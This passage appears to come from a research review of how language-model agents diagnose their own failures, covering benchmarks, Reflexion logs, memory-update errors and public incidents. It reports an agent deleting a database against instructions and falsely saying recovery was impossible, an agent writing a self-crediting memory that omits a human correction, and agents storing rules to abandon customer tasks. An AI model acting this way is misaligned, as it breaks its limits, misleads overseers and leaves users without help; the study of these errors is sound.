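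Similarity, the paper's term, is the average overlap between each range the model gave and the closest true range. Recall is the average overlap between each true range and the closest range the model gave. If there were a second failure at steps 40 to 44 and the model gave only "15 to 24", its similarity would be 0.33 and its recall would be (0.33 + 0) / 2, or 0.17. A recall of 0.54 is therefore an average amount of overlap and doesn't mean that the model found 54% of the failures.

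| Measure | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Localization similarity | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Localization recall | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Correct failure type | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Explanation, graded by a model | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The detection scores are close to meaningless because every episode in the dataset contains a failure, so a model that always answered "yes" would apparently score 1.00. The prompt also shows the agent's final score next to the maximum. Even so, GPT-4.1 detected a problem in only 66% of group travel planning episodes, and Qwen3-32B in 60%. Agents complete about 95% of this task on average, and their remaining mistakes are subtle. The two models' explanations were also much worse than on other tasks, at 0.29 and 0.13, even though the episodes average only 6.5 steps. If stronger agents mostly fail in subtle ways, their failures may look more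 like these than like an agent stuck in a loop.

Models scored higher overall on explaining failures than on naming their types, perhaps because the types are hard to tell apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each explanation, giving 1 if it described the same underlying failure as the reference answer, 0.5 if it partly matched and 0 otherwise. The same model had also helped write the reference answers, so an explanation could score high partly because it resembled what Claude would have written.

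Huang and colleagues also counted how many episodes passed all three stages in sequence, where passing localization required a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.6. Both models passed all three in under 30% of episodes. About 6% of episodes failed at detection, and Huang and colleagues identify diagnosis as the main bottleneck.

That may not hold for single-step mistakes. In a separate analysis of whether agents later avoid the same failure, they give counts for this type alone. Of the 3,302 cases that passed detection, 77% failed localization, leaving 745. Of those, 51% failed diagnosis, leaving 363. The threshold is probably part of the reason so many cases fail localization. If the true range is one step, a two-step answer that includes it scores 0.5 and fails, so the model has to name exactly the right step even though the question asks for ranges.

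### How far the labels can be trusted

The quality of the labels limits how accurate a judge can be, and in Who&When even the experts were unsure of a good share of theirs. For BenchTrace, Huang and colleagues report how well the two annotator models agreed before the human expert got involved. They count two labels as a match if their ranges have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5. They then compute an F1 score, which is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of labels from both annotators. If one annotator marks three failures, the other marks two, and one pair matches, F1 is 2/5, or 0.4.

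Agreement between annotators on location ranged from 0.51 in ScienceWorld to 0.73 in ALFWorld. About half of the labels in ScienceWorld had no match from the other annotator, even under a looser threshold than the one applied to GPT-4.1. Agreement on the type of failure was weaker, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.23 in BabyAI and 0.30 in Jericho (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

These figures suggest that many episodes have more than one defensible answer, so some of the answers that BenchTrace counts as wrong are probably reasonable. The figures aren't a strict upper limit on a judge's accuracy, because the expert's decisions should have improved the final labels, and a very good judge could match those labels more often than the two annotators matched each other.

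People also disagree about the right step, at least on long logs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had more than one graduate student label 294 of their logs. Pairs of students chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's 30% with the structured method looks less bad compared with that 40.3% agreement than with 100%.

We can roughly estimate the ceiling on a judge's score. If each log has one right answer and two students rarely make the same mistake, they agree mainly when both are right. A 40.3% agreement rate then implies that each student is right about 63% of the time (√0.403). A judge as good as a student would therefore score about 63% against perfect labels, and less against the actual labels.

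Other annotators have agreed much more. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people label each of 486 failures. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several annotators, was 0.91 for customer-service logs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for software logs that averaged 120. So people can label the decisive step reliably, at least in some domains and with a clear enough rule.

A judge can understand a failure correctly and still be marked wrong if it doesn't know the annotators' rule for choosing the decisive step. When Naagarajan and Streif told their judge to count the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step in customer-service failures, its accuracy rose to 85% on one set of tasks and 31% on another. They concluded that most of its earlier errors came from defining "decisive" differently. Even with this instruction, the judge did worse than a rule that always names the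 last step, which is right 96% of the time on their retail tasks.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and attributes much of the models' apparent weakness to benchmarks that accept only one answer. It instead collects several experts' views on each failure. This suits cases where either of two mistakes would have caused the failure, or where the chance of success eroded gradually. But accepting several answers doesn't excuse every error, because an answer 14.5 steps late in a coding run is usually too late to help the agent avoid the mistake, whichever label we prefer.

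### Someone else's transcript and one's own

In most of these tests, the judge reads a transcript that another agent produced. It also gets more help than a reflecting agent does, because it is told to identify a specific step or range. BenchTrace even supplies the true range before the judge has to explain what went wrong. An agent in the Reflexion loop receives a failure signal and has to work out the rest in one piece of free text.

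It is unclear whether a model has more trouble finding the step that caused a failure when the transcript is its own. A model that misread the task while acting might misread it the same way afterwards. There is also a selection effect, because an agent's own failures are ones it couldn't avoid, while a strong judge reading a weaker agent's log will often see mistakes it wouldn't have made itself.

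On the other hand, an agent may have access to more of its own reasoning than an outsider does, and Xu and Gao's judges did far worse without the reasoning. According to Zheng and colleagues, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that complete execution records can make attribution substantially more accurate. But the reasoning can also mislead. In the mug episode, the agent wrote that it had found a lamp on desk 2, where there was none.

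No one seems to have published an experiment that compares how well a model answers the same questions about matched failures from its own runs and from another agent's. BenchTrace could be used for this comparison because the dataset records which model produced each episode, but Huang and colleagues report only pooled scores.

A few studies come closer to testing whether models find the right step. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) asks a model to find the first error in its own solution and compares its answer with that of a Claude Opus model. The test covers a chain of reasoning with no environment, and the prompt tells the model to look for the origin of the error, not the symptom. *My FAULT* (2026) trains agents on their own diagnoses. In one of its household episodes, about a tenth of the blame went to the step where the agent checked the tomato and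 found it still cold.

The nearest thing to a direct comparison is in *EvoGroup* (2026), which concerns agents that work in group conversations. Its agents reflected on their own failures without going back over the full trajectory, and a separate analysis agent then diagnosed the same failures from the complete log:

| Agreement between the reflection and the log-based diagnosis | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.5 |
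|---|---|---|
| Where the problem was | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| What caused it | 49.2% | 62.0% |
| Whether evidence in the log supports the diagnosis | 7.1% | 16.8% |

The agreement on location isn't comparable to the scores in the step-level tests, though it is higher than almost all of them. *EvoGroup* asks only for the problem region, which is easier to identify than an exact step, and checks the answer against another model's diagnosis, which may also be wrong. The drop from the first row to the second is more informative, because both rows use the same failures and the same standard. These agents were much better at locating the problem than at explaining it, and the log rarely supported their explanations. *EvoGroup* therefore uses the reflections as a quick way to find the part of the log worth reading, and leaves the cause to the analysis agent.

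## What agents wrote after their own failures: studies of run logs

Run logs contain the reflections agents write after failures when nobody asks them to name the step at fault, in the same form the agents will read on their next attempt. But most logs aren't labeled with the true cause of each failure, so researchers have to work it out themselves or find an easier way to tell that a reflection is wrong.

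### Repeated reflections in the old Reflexion logs

Dixit and colleagues looked for repeated explanations in the public logs of Reflexion runs. If an agent keeps failing and keeps writing the same explanation, the explanation is probably wrong, or at least isn't helping. In the ALFWorld logs, an agent using gpt-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old, had up to 15 attempts at each of the 134 test tasks and needed at least one reflection on 50 of them.

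For each of these tasks, Dixit and colleagues calculated a repetition rate:

repetition rate = (later reflections that closely match an earlier one) / (all later reflections)

The rate is the share of reflections after the first that closely match an earlier one. Two reflections match closely if a standard program for comparing character strings scores their similarity at 0.85 or higher out of 1. For example, if an agent writes five reflections, and the second is almost the same as the first and the fourth almost the same as the second, then two of the four reflections after the first are repeats and the rate is 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call an agent's memory of a task "frozen" when the rate is 0.5 or higher.

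By this definition, 16 of the 50 tasks had frozen memories. These tasks took the agent an average of 7.6 attempts, compared with 1.5 for the other 34. The correlation between the repetition rate and the number of attempts was 0.81.

Some of that correlation comes from how the rate is calculated. An agent that writes ten reflections has nine chances to repeat itself, but one that succeeds after its first reflection has none. Many of the 34 quickly solved tasks can have had only one reflection.

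The rate also measures similarity in wording rather than meaning. "I should have looked for the desklamp on desk 1 before taking the mug" and the same sentence about desk 2 have a similarity of about 0.99, so the second counts as a repeat even if the agent has just corrected its mistake. An agent that expresses one false belief in five different ways would get a rate of zero. In the Reflexion loop, the model also has its old reflections in its context when it writes a new one, so it may repeat them simply because it tends to copy text.

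### Did the agent forget what its task was?

Dixit and colleagues also checked whether each reflection on the 16 frozen tasks named the task's object. None of the 121 reflections did. In task 22, the one with the cool mug and the coffee machine, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The reflections in tasks 20 and 41 also had both the object and the destination wrong. In tasks 106, 113 and 118, they had the right destination but the wrong object.

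Checking whether a reflection names the right object is a crude test of whether it identifies the right cause. Of the three invented misattributions for the episode with the mug and the desklamp, two would pass because they mention the mug, including the one that misstates the task by claiming that the mug belonged on desk 2. The third, about the broken lamp, would fail, but so would an accurate reflection such as "I walked away from the lamp on desk 1". Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a reflection can name the right object and still get the cause wrong. When they reran the 16 tasks with gpt-4o-mini, all 142 reflections named the right object, but the agent solved only two tasks.

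Even a crude test shouldn't give exactly zero, though. If the reflections for each task had a one-in-five chance of naming the right object, the chance that none of the 16 tasks' reflections did so would be only about 3%. So either the agent was systematically wrong about what it had to do, or the count is flawed.

Dixit and colleagues identified the right object for each task from the name of its game file. This works only if the logs and game files are in the same order, so that log 22 and game file 22 belong to the same task. If they aren't, most reflections would seem to be about the wrong object, however good they were. The paper reports no check that the orders match, so this error remains possible.

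Several details make a mismatch plausible. The paper's results table gives the number of attempts it took to solve each of the 16 tasks in the old logs. These numbers range from 2 to 14 and add up to 121, the same as the number of reflections, which suggests that the agent wrote one reflection per failure and then succeeded. For task 22, this would mean that the agent wrote about a tomato and a microwave 14 times and then put a cool mug in a coffee machine. Those reflections would fit better in the log of a task about a tomato, though the agent could have written them for task 22. Also, ten tasks that were solved within ten attempts in the old logs stayed unsolved in all of the paper's reruns, which also allowed ten attempts. This evidence is uncertain because the same table also counts all 16 tasks as unsolved in the old logs.

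The reflections had the right destination in three tasks, which counts against a mismatch. If the lists were in unrelated orders, the destinations would match only by chance, but ALFWorld uses some destinations often enough that a few such matches wouldn't be surprising.

A mismatch couldn't affect the gpt-4o-mini runs in the same way, since the researchers started those tasks themselves. A fresh run of the ordinary Reflexion loop with gpt-3.5-turbo would be the useful comparison, but the paper gives no object count for one. Anyone with the public logs could more easily check for a mismatch by comparing the task stated in each trajectory with the game files. Until someone does, the 0 of 121 is weak evidence that agents forget their tasks.

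### Does a more specific outcome signal help?

In WebShop, the agent seems to have kept the right task in mind but learned little from failing it. Dixit and colleagues found frozen memories in 55 of 67 shopping tasks. In 121 (56%) of the 218 reflections in those memories, the agent reported only a symptom, such as "I clicked the wrong item", without saying whether the size, colour or price was wrong. The repeat of the number 121 appears to be a coincidence. Dixit and colleagues don't explain how they sorted the reflections or describe what the agent blamed in the other 97, so we can't assume that those were correct.

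Dixit and colleagues blame the pass-or-fail signal for these failures. In support, they compare four sets of Reflexion logs, including one where the agent saw failing unit tests:

| Environment | Outcome signal, as the paper classes it | "Frozen" tasks | What "frozen" means here |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Pass or fail | 16 of 50 (32%) | Repetition rate of at least 0.5 |
| WebShop | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 (82%) | Repetition rate of at least 0.5 |
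| HotpotQA | Pass or fail | 46 of 100 (46%) | No correct answer in seven attempts |
| HumanEval | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) | Repetition rate of at least 0.5 |

The percentages fit the explanation, since HumanEval has the most specific signal and the lowest rate. But the HotpotQA figure doesn't belong in the comparison, because it counts questions the agent never answered correctly, regardless of its reflections. The paper also reports that the HotpotQA agent corrected a wrong answer only 5.9% of the time, and contrasts this with 64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop, but those two numbers are average repetition rates, where higher is worse. The claim that the agent corrects itself almost ten times as often on HumanEval as on HotpotQA has the same problem, since it seems to compare HumanEval's average repetition rate of 0.59 with HotpotQA's correction rate of 0.059.

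Without HotpotQA, the comparison covers three environments. If the true rates in ALFWorld and HumanEval were equal, samples of 50 and 23 would still differ by this much about a quarter of the time. The difference between ALFWorld and WebShop is far larger, at 50 points, even though the paper puts both in the pass-or-fail group. So something other than the type of signal must have a big effect. Two possible causes are the number of attempts and the variety in how agents word their reflections on different kinds of task.

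Task difficulty is another possible explanation. When a task is beyond the agent, it fails many times and has little new to write, so the failures may cause the repetition rather than result from it. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their reruns the agent failed 14 of the 16 frozen ALFWorld tasks even when they wiped its memory before each attempt.

In one HumanEval problem, the diagnosis the agent kept repeating may have been right. The task was to find where a polynomial equals zero, and the agent wrote nine times that its program "does not update lower_bound and upper_bound". Dixit and colleagues count this as a failure of diagnosis because the agent never identified which input made the program loop forever, or why the bounds failed to converge. But they also attribute the program's failure to a mistake in its binary search, which works by moving those two bounds closer together.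 The agent may have been looking at the right part of the program without knowing how to fix it.

The logs show that this old agent often repeated itself and that in WebShop it often described symptoms. The four rates are a weak test of the idea that specific feedback leads to better diagnoses, though the idea is reasonable.

### Four kinds of error in newer agents' lessons

A more direct method is to read each reflection alongside its trajectory and judge what the reflection gets wrong. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues paid three annotators to do this in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), for agents using the open model Qwen3.5-27B and the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol.

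The agents stored lessons for later tasks in one of three ways. ReasoningBank keeps a growing collection of short memory entries. SkillOpt revises a document of instructions and keeps a revision only if it improves results on a separate set of tasks. Evo-Harness keeps both general strategies and guidance for particular kinds of task. For each update to the stored lessons, the annotators read the task, the failed trajectory, the reflection and the resulting change. They could mark more than one type of error per update.

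These agents had a harder job than a Reflexion agent. They worked on tasks that the same model had already failed three times, and nobody told them that they had failed. They saw the environment's response to each action, but no score or correct answer.

Zhao and colleagues call the first type of error false success, in which the agent credits something that contributed to the failure. In one ALFWorld task, an agent had to examine a statue under a desklamp. It spent its first 20 steps on ten drawers, then found the statue on the first shelf it tried. It left the statue there and used up its remaining steps looking for the lamp. The memory entry praises the agent for having "successfully located the target statue" through an orderly search, and recommends that future agents also finish one type of container before starting another. A Reflexion agent would be less likely to write this, because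 it would be told that the episode had failed.

This study uses "misattribution" more broadly than the term has been used so far, to include overlooking the real cause as well as blaming something else. In the worked example, an agent on a shopping website had to open the category "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" under office products. It opened "Racks, Shelves & Drawers" under home and kitchen, decided this was close enough, and reported success. The lesson it wrote was to confirm the current category by looking at the page's filters and labels. But the agent had already done that and had read the label correctly, and its mistake was to accept a category with a different name.

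An agent can also diagnose a failure correctly but store an inaccurate version of the lesson, an error Zhao and colleagues call distortion. In WebShop, an agent tried to start a new search from a page of results and got an error. In its reflection, it correctly wrote that it had to click "Back to Search" before searching again. But the rule it stored was to click "Back to Search" whenever it was on a results page, so an agent that followed the rule could never open a product.

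The last type, harmful guidance, is an unsupported judgment that becomes an instruction likely to cause more failures. In a simulated phone-support task, an agent had trouble explaining some settings to a customer. It recorded that after three failed explanations, an agent should stop troubleshooting and transfer the customer to a human. In a later conversation, the customer asked which buttons to press, and the agent planned to give simple directions, but then cited the stored rule and transferred the call with six required actions not done. In another, the agent confused the customer by telling them to look for menu items that were really the names of internal functions, then counted their failures to find them towards the limit of three. Zhao and colleagues caution that they didn't repeat these conversations without the rule, so they can't be sure that deleting it would have led to success.

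The annotators found all four types in every group of updates:

| Environment | Model and lesson store | Updates (inferred) | False success | Misattribution | Distortion | Harmful guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen, ReasoningBank | 172 | 41.3% | 46.5% | 32.6% | 35.5% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen, SkillOpt | 73 | 43.8% | 39.7% | 28.8% | 37.0% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen, Evo-Harness | 127 | 29.9% | 38.6% | 31.5% | 36.2% |
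| ALFWorld | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 113 | 21.2% | 31.0% | 25.7% | 23.9% |
| Customer service | Qwen, ReasoningBank | 47 | 34.0% | 53.2% | 29.8% | 42.6% |
| Customer service | Qwen, SkillOpt | 37 | 37.8% | 48.6% | 35.1% | 43.2% |
| Customer service | Qwen, Evo-Harness | 43 | 27.9% | 44.2% | 34.9% | 32.6% |
| Customer service | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 41 | 31.7% | 39.0% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| WebShop | Qwen, SkillOpt | 67 | 43.3% | 31.3% | 23.9% | 38.8% |
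| WebShop | Qwen, Evo-Harness | 71 | 28.2% | 32.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |
| WebShop | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 61 | 19.7% | 24.6% | 26.2% | 23.0% |

Misattribution therefore affected between 31.3% and 53.2% of the updates for Qwen3.5-27B, and between 24.6% and 39.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures for the four types can't be added to get a total error rate, because one update can have several errors. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many updates had no errors.

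They also don't report how many updates the annotators reviewed, even in the appendix that describes the annotation, so the table gives the smallest number that could produce all four percentages in each row. For instance, the percentages for ReasoningBank in customer service are what you would get if, out of 47 updates, 25 had misattribution, 16 had false success, and 14 and 20 had the other two errors. Samples this small leave a lot of uncertainty. With 41 updates, the 39.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 54%.

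The ranges also make the difference between the models look clearer than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol used only Evo-Harness, so the fair comparison is with Qwen's Evo-Harness results. GPT-5.6 Sol's misattribution rate is 5 to 8 points lower than Qwen's in all three environments. Combined across environments, the rates are 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38% for Qwen, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. The models also reflected on different failures, because each worked on tasks it had repeatedly failed itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model, was probably explaining failures on harder tasks, which would make its lower rate more impressive, but the study can't separate the effect of the model from that of task difficulty.

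A bigger gap is that Zhao and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed. The labels depend on judgments about what caused a failure, and the students who labeled LongRCA Bench often disagreed about that. Zhao and colleagues' annotators had an easier question, because people can often tell that an explanation is wrong without knowing exactly which step caused the failure. In the category example, they can see without a rerun that the agent opened the wrong page. It is more debatable whether "three explanations" was a reasonable limit.

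Despite these problems, this is the most useful evidence so far on how often current agents blame the wrong thing for their own failures. The measured rates of 25% to 53% could easily be off by ten points or more, but the labeling would have to be very careless for the true rates to be negligible.

### An Othello agent that blames the end of the game

Zhao and colleagues' categories don't distinguish between blaming a step after the actual mistake and blaming one before it. Long games are a good place to look for these errors, because a move can cause a loss much later.

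In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied Othello on a board of 36 squares. Players place discs to trap lines of the opponent's discs, which are then flipped to the player's colour. A player with no legal move must pass, and the player with the most discs at the end wins. Beginners like to flip as many discs as they can, but this often leaves them with few moves later or gives the opponent a corner.

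In its 50th game, an agent that used ReasoningBank lost 12 discs to 24. At step 27 it noticed that it had only two legal moves left and wrote that it should choose between them by working through the consequences. At steps 31 and 33 it had no legal moves and had to pass. In the next game it wrote that the important question was which move would let it keep playing. It had to pass again at steps 31 and 33, and lost 11 to 25. In its reflection, the agent wrote that the game collapsed when it ran out of legal moves.

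That is a symptom, because running out of moves is usually the result of earlier choices. The agent didn't identify which of its moves had caused the problem, so the reflection gave it nothing specific to change in the opening or middle game. Its reflection after the first loss came closer to a cause. It wrote that it often talked about keeping its opponent out of the corners but that several of its moves had still given them away, though it didn't identify those moves.

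Guo and colleagues don't identify those moves either. To measure how well people and agents played, they used a program that scores each legal move by searching five moves ahead. They don't report its scores for these two games, so the claim that the real mistakes came earlier rests on general knowledge of Othello. The cases were also selected from the later games, and the paper doesn't report how often such cases occurred or name the language model behind the agent.

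The study also includes a comparison with people, which helps in judging how far the outcome signal explains the agents' failures. The typical human player won none of their first ten Othello games and none of their last ten. Yet 10 of the 11 players got better at choosing the right move in positions where the choice mattered most, while the agents' play improved only in short, unstable stretches. People must therefore have learned something from games they kept losing, perhaps by watching how the board changed instead of relying on the result. An agent's trajectory also records how the board changed.

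In another of the games, the player has to wall in a cat before it reaches the edge of the board. An agent built on a different design had already noted that it should close gaps shared by several escape routes. It still lost, because it placed its wall at the edge only when the cat was one step away. It then added to its notes, but lost the next game in almost the same way. The agent seems to have diagnosed its failure correctly but not acted on the diagnosis in time.

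### Public cases

A few agents have made credit assignment errors in public. People share these cases because they are striking or funny, so we can't use them to estimate how common the errors are. But they show what misattribution can look like outside a benchmark, in agents that keep notes for days or weeks.

The best example comes from AI Village, an ongoing experiment in which language models get virtual desktop computers and pursue goals together (*The Best Lack All Conviction*). In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz describe how Gemini 2.5 Pro came to blame its difficulties on faults in the platform. It led the other agents in a week of debugging, during which they recorded 26 bugs, and it invented names for families of them. The project's director then told the agents that most of the problems were user error.

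One of the supposed faults was the "chat-to-calculator bug". Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to click on a chat icon on its toolbar, and a calculator opened. The toolbar had no chat icon, so the agent had clicked on something else, but it attributed the result to a fault in the software. An agent makes a similar error when it tries to use a lamp on the wrong desk and concludes that the lamp is broken.

After the director's correction, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded in its memory that its catalogue of failures had come from its own mistakes. The entry refers to day 252 of the project, in December 2025. But the change doesn't seem to have lasted. During a later chess tournament, Gemini asked the staff for help with "game-breaking bugs" and withdrew when they suggested working around the bugs.

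Gemini 3 Pro instead asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer couldn't. It then wrote in its memory that it had disproved the bugs through its own testing, and left out the director's intervention. The entry was right about the bugs but wrong about how the agent had found out. This could give the agent less reason to listen to the next person who corrects it, because it would remember catching this mistake itself.

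Kozobarich and Horwitz are outside observers and describe their account as far from rigorous. The director's statement covers only most of the problems, so some of the 26 bugs may have been real. It is also hard to tell what the agents believed. Summaries of the Gemini models' reasoning often described a problem as a simple misclick, while the models' messages and memories continued to report bugs. The agents may have known better than they wrote, but Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate model produces the summaries.

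A false belief about the environment also got into the notes of a Gemini agent playing Pokémon Blue. The agent became fixated on finding an item called Tea, which exists in a remake but not in the original game, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokemon*. The model had probably learned about the remake in training and confused the two. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) explains that when an invented fact got onto the agent's list of goals, the agent would chase goals that were impossible or irrelevant. The system also replaced older messages with a summary about every 100 actions, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, so the agent may have had little of the original record to check its notes against.

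The agent wrote these notes during one very long game, not after a failed episode. Still, this is a documented case of an agent pursuing a task it didn't have, and it is stronger evidence for that kind of error than the disputed tomato and microwave. The first complete game took 813 hours and the second 406.5, but the developer changed the system in between, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from the search for Tea.

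The well-known Replit case is less relevant than it may seem. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin, despite an instruction not to change anything. When he asked about recovering the data, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reports that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes a description of the rollback feature that explicitly includes database changes.

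The agent's false claim was about whether the damage could be repaired, not what had caused it. The agent also explained the cause, telling Lemkin that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) adds that it described panicking when some of its queries came back empty. The empty results may well have contributed to the deletion. But "panicked" is the kind of explanation a person would give, and the agent produced it in answer to Lemkin's questions. Nothing in these reports confirms that explanation, so we can't count it as either a correct diagnosis or a misattribution.

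## What a wrong lesson does to later attempts

Researchers can tell from run logs that a lesson was false, but not whether the agent would have done better without it. To find that out, they have to change its memory and run the agent again.

### Wiping an old agent's memory

Dixit and colleagues did this with the 16 ALFWorld tasks on which the old Reflexion agent kept writing near-identical reflections. They allowed ten attempts per task under four new conditions and compared the results with the old logs:

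| What the agent had after a failure | Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reflections (old logs) | gpt-3.5-turbo | 0, according to the paper |
| Nothing, because the program wiped its memory | gpt-3.5-turbo | 2 |
| Reflections that had to quote a failed step, give a cause and make a plan | gpt-3.5-turbo | 2 |
| Reflections based on a program's list of failed actions | gpt-3.5-turbo | 3 |
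| Its own reflections | gpt-4o-mini | 2 |

The agent solved tasks 31 and 97 in one trial each when its memory was wiped before every attempt. Both tasks involve examining an object under a lamp, and in the old logs they took 7 and 8 trials. Dixit and colleagues conclude that false reflections had kept the agent from solving tasks it could do.

"One trial" here seems to mean one failure before the success. The old agent's other 34 tasks averaged 1.5 trials, even though it had failed each of them at least once and so needed at least two attempts. And gpt-4o-mini wrote 142 reflections, which is exactly ten for each of its 14 unsolved tasks and one for each of the two it solved. So the agent without memory probably failed once and then succeeded, where the old agent had failed seven or eight times. If it had solved these tasks on the first attempt, the missing memory couldn't be the reason, because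 an agent has no reflections on its first attempt under any condition.

An agent with an even chance of success on each attempt would fail seven times in a row less than 1% of the time. However, the old runs covered 134 tasks, and Dixit and colleagues picked tasks with repetitive reflections, which tend to be the ones with many failures. Tasks picked this way will usually look easier on a second run, because some of the failures were bad luck. The agents that kept their memories in the reruns also solved both tasks in one or two trials, so having a memory didn't make these tasks hard.

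The figures for the old logs are hard to interpret. In the results table, the old agent's trial counts add up to 121, and all 16 tasks are listed as unsolved. According to the text, the agent solved none of them within ten trials, yet 12 of the counts are below 10. Every count is marked with a dagger, but the paper has no note explaining it.

If the counts are right, the old agent solved 12 of the tasks within ten attempts and the other four within 15. In that case, wiping its memory made it faster on two tasks but caused it to fail ten others, which would be an argument for keeping the memory. It would also be wrong to call the remaining 14 tasks too hard for the agent, as Dixit and colleagues do, because the old agent solved one of them after two failures. The agent also solved another of the 14, task 35, in a later rerun.

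More likely, the reruns differed from the old runs in some other way, such as the version of gpt-3.5-turbo. If the logs and game files are in different orders, as the object counts suggested they might be, the "7 trials" and the "1 trial" refer to different tasks. Without a fresh run of the ordinary Reflexion loop for comparison, the reruns are weak evidence that false memories caused the failures.

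Wiping a memory also deletes whatever was true and useful in it. In *StateWise* (2026), agents worked through 150 cases with one record in their memory correct, corrupted or missing, and everything else unchanged. The corrupted record substantially impaired their work and led to unsafe actions. Removing it reduced the harm, but the agents then lacked information they needed. These records held facts about the current job, not lessons from past failures, but a reflection can have the same problem. The one about the mug and the desklamp combined a wrong diagnosis with the lamp's true location, so deleting it would also have removed the location.

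### Listing the failed actions

The agent solved a third task when a program searched the trajectory for repeated commands and commands that had returned "Nothing happens", and added both to the reflection prompt. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86% (134 of 156).

We can learn little about the agent's diagnoses from this rise, because the new prompt restated the task and told the agent to name the exact objects, so the agent could copy the right one. If the 0% came from mismatched files, the comparison was unfair from the start. The total of 156 is also odd, because ten reflections for each of the 13 unsolved tasks and a few for the solved ones would make about 137.

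A list of failed commands is also mostly a list of symptoms. In the invented episode where the agent takes a cup instead of a mug, the list would include the last command, to put the cup in the coffee machine, but not the command to take the cup, because that one worked.

In Task 35, the extra one the agent solved, it had to examine a mug with a desklamp. Dixit and colleagues report that the agent spent its first three attempts following a search plan from a different room layout. The list of failed commands then prompted it to look for another desklamp, and it succeeded. But an agent that wrongly thought the first lamp was broken would also have looked for another. So the list may have helped by getting the agent to try something new, whether or not it understood its mistake.

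On four HumanEval problems, the program listed the failing test and the type of error instead. All 18 new reflections mentioned the error type, but the agent solved two of the four problems, the same number as in the old logs. It failed one it had previously solved. The agent solved the other, newly solved problem on its first attempt, before it had written any reflection, so the list can't explain that success.

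A reflection can spoil the next attempt through its format even when its content is accurate. The agent using gpt-4o-mini named the right object every time but solved only tasks 31 and 97. Its reflections were numbered lists of general advice, and in one task it began to output planning text instead of commands, so the game returned "Nothing happens" at every step for nine consecutive attempts. In another run, with the list of failed actions, the agent typed "check shelf 1 for book" instead of "go to shelf 1" and kept sending invalid commands for 47 steps.

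### Placing an agent just before a familiar mistake

The reruns have another weakness, which is that each agent meets different failures and so learns from different material. Huang and colleagues control this in the second half of BenchTrace, where they choose both the failure an agent learns from and the situation that tests it:

1. The agent receives the record of a failed episode that contains a certain type of mistake, and updates its memory in its usual way.
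2. It receives zero, four or nine further records, none of which contain that type of mistake.
3. The program puts the agent into an episode that contains a similar mistake, at the point just before the mistake occurred.
4. The agent continues from there, and the program checks whether it makes the mistake.

The failure avoidance rate is the share of tests in which the agent doesn't make the target mistake:

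failure avoidance rate = (tests in which the agent avoids the target mistake) / (all tests)

The agent counts as avoiding a single-step mistake if the environment never repeats its reply to the original mistake. It counts as avoiding a longer one, such as walking in circles, if no stretch of the same length reproduces half or more of the original replies. Huang and colleagues checked this rule on 180 tests against the judgments of a person and of Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the 132 tests where the person and the model agreed, the rule matched their judgment 81.8% of the time. They left out the other 48, which were probably harder to judge.

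An agent can avoid a past mistake and still do badly at the task. If it wrongly believes a coffee machine is broken, it will stay away from it, and BenchTrace would count this as avoiding the failed attempt to use it. In BabyAI, an agent design called ReMem, which edits its stored memories, won 33.5% of episodes but avoided 14.6% of target mistakes, while a simpler design that looks up similar past episodes won 8.9% and avoided 40.5%.

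For Reflexion itself, the lessons made little difference to either measure. These are the results with Qwen3-32B, compared with an agent that keeps no lessons:

| Environment | Score without lessons | Score with Reflexion | Avoidance without lessons | Avoidance with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho | 23.5% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 31.9% |
| ALFWorld | 50.7% | 50.6% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| BabyAI | 4.9% | 13.4% | 24.0% | 24.5% |
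| ScienceWorld | 26.6% | 27.4% | 51.2% | 57.9% |
| Shopping | 9.2% | 8.6% | 57.8% | 53.7% |
| Group travel planning | 41.1% | 38.0% | 33.6% | 35.9% |

GPT-4.1 explained past failures better than Qwen3-32B, but this didn't help it avoid repeating them. With Reflexion, its avoidance rate was 30.0% in Jericho and 16.5% in ALFWorld, slightly below its rates without lessons. Some other designs did better. MemRL learns which stored episodes are worth retrieving, and it raised GPT-4.1's avoidance rate in ALFWorld from 18.5% to 35.8%.

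### The right step with the wrong explanation

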